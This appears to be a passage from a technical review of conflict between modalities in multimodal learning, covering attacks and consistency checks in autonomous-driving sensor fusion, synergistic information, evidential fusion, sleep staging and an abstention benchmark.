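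The size of a conflict between sensors also does not reliably indicate how dangerous it is. *FlowCalib* (2026) compares a lidar turned by 3 degrees with a camera turned by 3 degrees the other way. The mismatch is the same in both cases, but detection suffers mainly when the lidar is turned, because the system relies on it to locate objects.

Timing errors follow the same pattern. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, delayed one sensor's data relative to the other's. On KITTI, where the lidar completes about ten scans a second, delaying the lidar by one scan lowered one system's score for detecting cars from 84.1 to 9.7 out of 100. Delaying the camera had almost no effect. A car approaching at a relative speed of 20 metres per second moves two metres in a tenth of a second, so old lidar data puts it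 in the wrong place.

### Consistency checks and their false alarms

In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) compare camera and lidar detections only within a zone that the vehicle might soon enter, calculated from its speed, steering angle and braking distance. The system compares each object's class, distance and size, and raises an alarm if the differences exceed set limits. They limit the zone because the sensors differ in range and field of view, so comparing all objects would produce frequent mismatches that do not matter.

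Aslam and colleagues tested their check for conflicts between detectors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park, using a box with a poster of a car on it. The camera detector classified the poster as a truck, while the lidar detector assigned it no vehicle class. When the box entered the zone, the conflict triggered an emergency stop. The check worked as intended, but the box was a real obstacle, so stopping was sensible whichever detector was right. The design calls for a majority among several detectors, but this test used only two. They describe the evaluation as qualitative and report no detection or false-alarm rates.

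Shahriar and colleagues do measure detection, but of delayed data rather than false objects. They train a network to map camera and lidar data into a common set of features, then calculate how similar the two sensors' features are over three consecutive messages. A second model learns the normal pattern of similarity from attack-free data and flags departures from it. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the check ranks a random attacked case as more suspicious than a random normal one, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

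| Type of delay | KITTI | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random | 0.92 | 0.88 |

Random delays are harder to detect because they resemble ordinary timing jitter. The AUC averages over all possible alarm thresholds, so it does not show how many false alarms a driver would get at a useful detection rate. At ten checks a second, even a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean six false alarms a minute. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce this number, but by less if whatever harmlessly triggers the alarm persists from one check to the next. The check learned what is normal from the same datasets used to test it, and Shahriar and colleagues warn that it may not generalise to new driving conditions or adaptive attacks.

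A check that compares distances could address the weakness that Hallyburton and colleagues found. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, suggest this measure for a camera and a radar:

- Depth disagreement = |d_A − d_B| / (σ_A + σ_B + ε)

Here d_A and d_B are the two sensors' distance estimates, σ_A and σ_B are their uncertainties, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The same formula would work for a camera and a lidar if the camera system can estimate distance, for example from an object's apparent size. Suppose the camera system places a car at 30 metres with an uncertainty of 3 metres, and the lidar has an uncertainty of 0.1 metres. A false lidar object at 40 metres gives a disagreement of 3.2, but one at 33 metres gives only 0.97, which ordinary error could explain. If the camera's uncertainty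 rises to 10 metres, the disagreement for the false object at 40 metres also falls to about 1.

Zhou and colleagues did not test this check. To help identify the faulty sensor, they also propose predicting the current scene from earlier ones and comparing each sensor's data with the prediction.

Always trusting the same sensor when sensors conflict is risky. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments on five camera-radar systems, the strongest attack with false radar targets lowered the average precision of the two object detectors by only 0.8 and 3.8 points. Attacks on the camera did far more damage. Zhou and colleagues explain that such systems depend heavily on the camera and often filter out radar data that contradict it. This filtering protects the systems from false radar signals but also discards correct radar data when the camera is under attack.

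### When several sensors agree on something false

An attacker who can falsify both sensors can avoid creating a conflict between them. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, added a false car or pedestrian to the same place in the camera and lidar data of 400 KITTI scenes. The system reported the false object in 342 of them, or 85.5%. The rate was 88% for cars and 83% for pedestrians, a difference small enough to be due to chance with 200 scenes each. Khan and Hasan altered recorded data and did not carry out the attack physically. On a road, the attacker would also have to keep both false signals aligned in space and time as the vehicle moved.

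The experiment shows that the system accepts matching false camera and lidar data, but it does not measure how much easier the match makes the attack. Khan and Hasan did not repeat the test with the false object in only one sensor's data. If the false lidar data alone had deceived the system in 85% of scenes, the matching camera image would have added nothing. They describe the target as a fusion system built on the detector PointPillars, which Hallyburton and colleagues classify as using only lidar. The system also uses early fusion, so it has no separate predictions to compare.

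Adding sensors does not guarantee that most of them will be unaffected by an attack. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes an attack in which a single physical object interferes with a camera, a lidar and a radar at the same time. There is still little evidence on such attacks, and *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on vehicle perception, calls attacks on the fusion process relatively under-explored.

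Camera and lidar data can also match each other but be out of date. When Shahriar and colleagues delayed only the lidar by one frame on nuScenes, the score for detecting cars fell from 88.8 to 30.5. Delaying both sensors by one frame lowered it to 9.6, even though the camera and lidar data then came from the same moment. Comparing the two sensors cannot reveal a delay they share, so the system needs an independent reference to detect it, such as a secure clock or measurements of the vehicle's own motion.

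## Disagreement that occurs naturally in clean data

When a camera and a lidar conflict, one of them has usually missed or misplaced something. In other tasks, the views can conflict even though each is accurate, and sometimes the conflict itself reveals the answer. The task in MUStARD, a set of 690 clips from television shows, is to decide whether a line is sarcastic. In one clip, the speaker says how much everyone is looking forward to hearing a story, and only the speaker's face shows the sarcasm.

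Robustness tests often replace one view and keep the label, which turns the conflict into an error. Kontras, Gagaleska and colleagues (2026), in *SynIB*, also replaced one view, but they made the conflict the basis for the label. They replaced the sound in clips of people expressing emotions with a recording of a contradicting emotion, and labelled the result "ironic". On these clips, a system that discounts conflicting views would weaken the evidence for the correct answer.

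### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Information theory offers a way to sort these cases. Liang, Ling and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Learning Without Labeled Multi-Modal Data*, divide what two views reveal about a label into four parts:

- Total information = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

R is redundant information, which either view provides alone. U₁ and U₂ are the information unique to the first and second views, respectively. S is synergistic information, which is available only from both views together.

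The smallest examples use one bit per view, with 0 and 1 equally likely. In each row of the table, the two views together determine the label, so their total information about it is one bit. The last column gives the plain distance between the best predictions that classifiers A and B can make from their own views.

| Rule for the label | Kind of information | A's best prediction | B's best prediction | Distance |
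|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits equal the label | Redundant | Certain | Certain | 0 |
| A's bit equals the label, B's is unrelated | Unique to A | Certain | 50/50 | 0.5 |
| The label is 1 if exactly one bit is 1 | Synergistic | 50/50 | 50/50 | 0 |

The last rule is called exclusive-or. A bit of 1 in the first view goes with label 0 half the time and label 1 the other half, so neither classifier can do better than guessing.

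To separate synergy from the rest, Liang and colleagues consider every joint distribution in which each view alone has the same relationship to the label as in the real data. They then find the distribution in which the two views together provide the least information about the label. Synergy is the amount by which the information in the real data exceeds that minimum. For exclusive-or, the minimum is zero, because a label unrelated to both bits would have the same relationship to each bit alone as the real label does. The full bit of information about the label is therefore synergistic.

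A disagreement penalty affects the three cases differently. It does no harm when the information is redundant. When the information is unique to A, B cannot learn to predict the label from its own view, so training can reduce the distance between their predictions only by making A less certain. Xu and colleagues' conflictive degree avoids this in the pure case, because B has no evidence. With exclusive-or, both classifiers already predict 50/50, so the penalty has no effect. The system still fails because it uses late fusion, and no rule can recover the label from two 50/50 predictions.

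A penalty on internal features is more dangerous in the exclusive-or case. Because the two bits are independent, features computed separately from each can match on every input only if they are constant. A network that fused these constant features would have no information about either bit.

Sridharan and Kakade's ε, which measures how far views fall short of redundancy, does not distinguish the last two cases, because the information that one view adds to the other is the sum of its unique information and the synergy. A large ε therefore indicates that enforcing agreement may be harmful, but not whether the designer needs to protect one classifier or abandon late fusion.

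### What disagreement reveals about synergy

Liang and colleagues prove a lower limit on synergy that uses only separately trained classifiers:

- S ≥ c × α − the larger of U₁ and U₂

Here α is the average disagreement between the best possible single-view classifiers, and c is a constant that depends on the number of classes and the measure of disagreement. The experiments use the squared difference and set c to 1. The best possible classifiers can disagree only if one view has information the other lacks or if the views need to be read together. Subtracting the unique information therefore gives a lower bound on synergy. Badly trained classifiers can disagree for other reasons, so the bound does not apply to them.

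They estimated these quantities on real data after grouping each view into 20 clusters. The table gives three of their datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Disagreement | Lower limit on synergy | Estimated synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUStARD | Sarcasm in television clips | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| UR-FUNNY | Humour in recorded talks | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| MIMIC | Death and disease from patient records and sensors | 0.13 | −0.12 | 0.02 |

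MUStARD and MIMIC have almost the same disagreement, but MUStARD has about 20 times as much synergy. On MIMIC, the classifiers disagree because the patient records contain 0.25 bits of information that the sensor readings lack. A penalty there would pull the patient-record classifier towards the sensor classifier, which has less information. UR-FUNNY has considerable synergy but hardly any disagreement, as in the exclusive-or example. Disagreement is therefore a poor guide to synergy unless the designer also knows how much information is unique to each modality. Even then, the limit accounts for only a quarter of the synergy on MUStARD.

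Liang and colleagues describe synergy as the case in which the correct joint prediction differs from both single-view predictions. In a two-class task, such as detecting sarcasm, this can happen only when the single-view classifiers agree. Kontras and colleagues found that all of their single-modality models were wrong on 12.7% of test examples in MUStARD, 11.6% in UR-FUNNY and 26.5% in Hateful Memes, where an image and its caption may be hateful only in combination. With two classes, models that are all wrong must have given the same answer, so an alarm triggered by disagreement between their predicted classes would miss all of these examples.

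Liang and colleagues collected published accuracies that also suggest combining separate predictions is not enough to detect sarcasm. On MUStARD, the best single-view model and the best simple fusion method (a category that includes averaging and voting) both reached 74%. More complex fusion, which lets features from different views interact, reached 79%. The figures come from different studies, so the comparison is rough.

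Kontras and colleagues go further by training against agreement. Their network makes one prediction from the intact views and others after noise has replaced part of one view. The loss rewards correct answers on the intact views and penalises confidence on the disrupted ones, because a network that stays confident with one view disrupted isn't relying on the combination. This raised accuracy by up to 7.8% on examples that depend on synergy and by up to 3.8% overall. If a sensor fails, however, a network trained this way may have needlessly low confidence even when the remaining view is good enough to identify the class.

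### Views that can only narrow down the answer

Other views, like the colour-blind observer's, can only narrow down the possible classes. Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-view Random-set Learning* that training such a view to name one class requires more information than the view contains and distorts its evidence. In their example, a text fits "neutral" or "fear", the accompanying image fits "surprise" or "fear", and the true class is "fear". Cai Xu, who led the work on the conflictive degree, is a co-author.

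Their method lets each classifier assign belief to pairs of classes as well as to single ones. Ten classes can form 1,023 sets, too many to learn, so the method keeps only a few pairs per view. It measures how often training examples of two classes lie close together in that view and selects the pairs that overlap most, up to one pair per class. Dempster's rule then multiplies the beliefs that two classifiers assign to their sets and gives each product to the classes the sets share. If the text classifier puts all its belief on {neutral, fear} and the image classifier on {surprise, fear}, all the combined belief goes to "fear".

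The two views in this example are compatible because both allow "fear", but a disagreement penalty would still penalise them. Splitting each pair evenly gives probabilities of one half each for "neutral" and "fear" from the text, and one half each for "surprise" and "fear" from the image. The plain distance between these predictions is 0.5. The conflict is zero if it is measured on the sets themselves, as the belief that falls on sets with no class in common. Zuo and colleagues do not use this measure as a penalty, but it would suit weak views better.

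They tested the random-set method on synthetic data with three classes and two views, gradually removing the information that separates the second and third classes in one view and the first and second in the other. The method's accuracy fell from 99.5% to 95.2%. Accuracy fell from 99.3% to 91.0% for CCML, a 2024 method that separates evidence shared between views from complementary evidence, and from 99.3% to 90.1% for a method that uses sets of classes but converts them to single classes before fusion. On eight real datasets, the random-set method averaged 90.9%, compared with 86.2% for the best competitor and 83.5% for Xu and colleagues' penalised method.

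The ablation gives much less support to the argument about weak views. On four of the real datasets, removing the pairs of classes lowered average accuracy by only 0.26 points, less than the variation between runs on most of them. On the same datasets, the full method is 12.3 points more accurate than Xu and colleagues' method, and the version without pairs is 12.0 points more accurate, so almost all of the advantage must come from other differences, such as the loss, the network or the fusion rule. Replacing Dempster's rule with averaging lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

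The example may explain why the pairs matter so little. If each classifier gives its two candidate classes a probability of one half, Dempster's rule multiplies the probabilities, and "fear" is again the only class with a nonzero probability. A classifier that can express "one of these two" as an even split therefore provides most of what fusion needs. The study's loss contains no agreement term, so its results do not show how much penalising disagreement harms a weak view.

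### Conflict in sleep recordings

Medical signals often differ in which classes they help distinguish. Sleep specialists divide a night into 30-second epochs and assign each to one of five stages: wakefulness, rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, and three stages of non-REM sleep called N1, N2 and N3. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records brain activity and shows distinctive waves for each non-REM stage. An electrooculogram (EOG) records eye movements and is mainly useful for recognising REM sleep.

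Tian and colleagues build this difference into their system. Two classifiers, one using the EEG alone and one using both signals, choose among all five stages. Two others, one using the EOG alone and one using both signals, choose only among wakefulness, REM and non-REM. Before fusion, the system divides evidence for non-REM equally among its three stages, so 9 units become 3 for each stage. This resembles Ganchev and colleagues' remedy of merging labels that a classifier cannot tell apart, but without the penalty.

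In one person's recording, 149 of 774 epochs had an average conflict above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. About 43% of these high-conflict epochs fell in transitions between sleep stages, compared with 9% of medium-conflict epochs and 7% of low-conflict ones. By these figures, transitions made up about 15% of the night, and more than half of the transition epochs had high conflict. Tian and colleagues explain that transition epochs contain features of both stages, and that the EEG and EOG respond to these features differently. Human experts also find these epochs hard to label. The classifiers can therefore disagree when neither signal is faulty, and a penalty would train them to agree on a distinction that is unclear in the recording.

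Part of the measured conflict, however, is an artefact. Suppose all four classifiers are certain and correct during N2 sleep. The two that distinguish five stages put all their evidence on N2, and the other two spread theirs evenly over N1, N2 and N3. Tian and colleagues' formula then gives a conflict of 0.67 for five of the six pairs and zero for the sixth, an average of 0.56, although no classifier contradicts another. More than half of the epochs in the recording had a conflict between 0.3 and 0.6, and many may be ordinary non-REM sleep. An alarm based on conflict would need a measure that treats "non-REM" and "N2" as compatible.

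In the ablation, the full system was 88.9% accurate on recordings from 62 people. Replacing its fusion rule with simple averaging lowered this to 87.4%, and using Xu and colleagues' rule lowered it to 88.4%. Giving every classifier all five stages, and removing one of the four classifiers, lowered it to 88.0%. Letting a classifier make only the distinctions its signal supports therefore seems to help slightly, though the paper gives no standard deviations for these figures.

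### When conflict is a reason not to answer

*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) tests whether general-purpose AI models can distinguish conflicts that leave the correct answer clear from those that leave it open. It uses 27 objects and events, such as a barking dog, that people can recognise from video, sound or text alone. Each of its 255 questions requires recognising the object or event and knowing a fact about it. The benchmark replaces none, one, two or all three of these channels with undamaged material about other objects, in every combination. A model can choose one of four answers or abstain.

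People worked out the correct answer by identifying what each channel showed and looking up which answer that supported. The table covers the half of the benchmark with computer-generated video and sound, and gives results for ten models that answered without first writing out their reasoning.

| Channels replaced | Abstention is right | Models abstain (lowest to highest) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
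| None | 0% | 0.4–8.2% | 90.0% |
| One | 0% | 2.5–18.2% | 81.2% |
| Two | 1.2% | 5.0–43.8% | 61.6% |
| Three | 97.6% | 14.9–81.4% | 52.6% |

The results for real video and sound are similar. Abstaining is the correct response in 98.4% of cases with all three channels replaced, and in at most 3.9% for any combination of two. The models abstained too often when there was an answer and too rarely when there wasn't. Their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Gemini 2.5's accuracy fell from 96.5% with intact channels to 60.0% with all three replaced, while its average confidence fell only from 99.7% to 96.9%. Asking models to reason step by step raised average accuracy to 65.7% with two channels replaced, but lowered it to 45.8% with three.

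Replacing the text lowered the models' average accuracy by almost 20 points, while replacing the video lowered it by 6 and replacing the sound by less than one. The models evidently did not take a majority vote, which would have found the answer because the two intact channels still agreed. Accuracy was 79.6% when only the text was intact and 36.4% when only the sound was.

The low abstention target for two replaced channels should be interpreted with care, because the three channels then usually show three different objects and nothing in them marks one as the original. A model can probably identify the original from the answer options, since the answers that fit the two replacements are often not among them, but a system on the road has no such list. When Al Nazi and colleagues removed the options, the two models they tested answered only 3–9% of these questions correctly, compared with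 about 66% when all channels were intact.

Even so, the benchmark shows that abstaining at every conflict is a crude rule. Seven of the eight combinations contain at least one replaced channel, and abstention is right in only about 15% of those cases. The benchmark tests already trained models, several of them now well behind the best, and does not compare training with and without a disagreement penalty.

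### Milder and more selective penalties

Defenders of disagreement penalties can reply that none of this rules out a penalty with a small weight, which may remove avoidable disagreement while still letting each classifier use information that only its own modality contains.

A calculation partly supports them. Suppose A's view indicates the correct one of two classes 80% of the time and B's view is uninformative. Without a penalty, A should give the indicated class a probability of 0.8. With the usual logarithmic loss and the plain distance as the penalty, a weight of 0.1 lowers this to 0.78 and a weight of 0.5 lowers it to 0.69. At weights of 1.2 or more, A's best output is 50/50, which carries no information about the class. A small weight therefore lowers A's confidence somewhat but does not change its answer. The exact values depend on the loss and on how the penalty counts pairs, so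 a designer would still have to try several weights.

Another option is to penalise only some pairs of views and to tolerate a certain amount of disagreement. Liang and colleagues tried this while giving a pretrained video model further training. The model learns by predicting hidden stretches of text, sound or video from the other two channels. They added a term that compares the predictions made from each of those channels alone:

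- Penalty for one pair = max(0, d − λ)

The distance d is one minus the cosine similarity of the two predictions, and λ is the tolerance. The penalty applies to any difference when λ is zero and to none when λ is infinite. The table gives accuracy without and with the penalty. The first three rows are averages over ten runs.

| Dataset | Pair compared | Tolerance λ | Without the term | With the term |
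|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-IQ (questions about social situations) | Text and video | 0 | 70.6 ± 0.6 | 71.1 ± 0.5 |
| UR-FUNNY | Text and video | 0.5 | 80.0 ± 0.7 | 80.7 ± 0.5 |
| MUStARD | Video and sound | 0 | 77.4 ± 0.8 | 78.1 ± 1.1 |

Accuracy also rose from 38.6% to 39.3% on matching cartoons with captions, where the model was different, and from 82% to 83% in a single run on questions about television shows.

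Under Liang and colleagues' formula, a tolerance of zero on MUStARD penalises every difference between the predictions from video and sound. The other two pairs had an infinite tolerance, so the term did not affect them. Compared with the original training, that run therefore adds an agreement requirement for one pair and relaxes none. Liang and colleagues present the gains as the benefit of allowing disagreement, but unless the code departs from the formula, the result favours a selective penalty, even on sarcasm.

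It is modest evidence either way. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the gain on MUStARD is about 1.6 standard errors, although Liang and colleagues report it as significant. Some of the gain could come from the further training if the original model did not receive the same amount. They also did not try penalising all three pairs at once, which would show whether sparing the other two matters. They report that the term lowered accuracy by up to one point when applied to text and sound. That is odd if the term works as the formula implies, because the text is largely a transcript of the sound, so making the two agree should barely reduce accuracy.

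A more principled version separates each view's features into a shared and a unique part and requires agreement only on the shared part. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 170 studies of multimodal learning and concludes that performance suffers measurably when training ignores information unique to one modality. It describes FactorCL, which learns shared and unique features separately, and CoMM, which aims to preserve redundant, unique and synergistic information together. Both methods apply the principle to features rather than to the predictions of modality-specific classifiers, so they do not test it on a disagreement penalty.

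CCML comes closer because it is an evidential classifier that treats shared and complementary evidence differently and relaxes the training requirements on the complementary part. Zuo and colleagues and Tian and colleagues each compared it with Xu and colleagues' penalised method. The table gives CCML's lead in percentage points.

| Dataset | Zuo and colleagues | Tian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
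| Handwritten digits | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Scene (places) | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| CUB (birds) | +0.7 | +1.3 |
| PIE (faces) | – | +0.7 |
| Caltech (objects) | +0.3 | – |
| MSRC (objects) | −3.3 | – |
| Leaves (plant species) | −5.8 | – |
| Prokaryotic (microbes) | 0.0 | – |
| MELD (conversations) | −1.3 | – |

CCML led on all four datasets in one benchmark but on only three of eight in the other, where its two clearest differences, on Leaves and MELD, were losses. These results do not consistently support the idea that protecting complementary evidence improves accuracy, and the methods differ in more than their treatment of shared evidence. The results also do not measure robustness, because all the inputs were undamaged. Zuo and colleagues' synthetic data would suit a direct test of that idea, since the distinctions missing from each view are known by construction, but they did not run Xu and colleagues'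 method on it.
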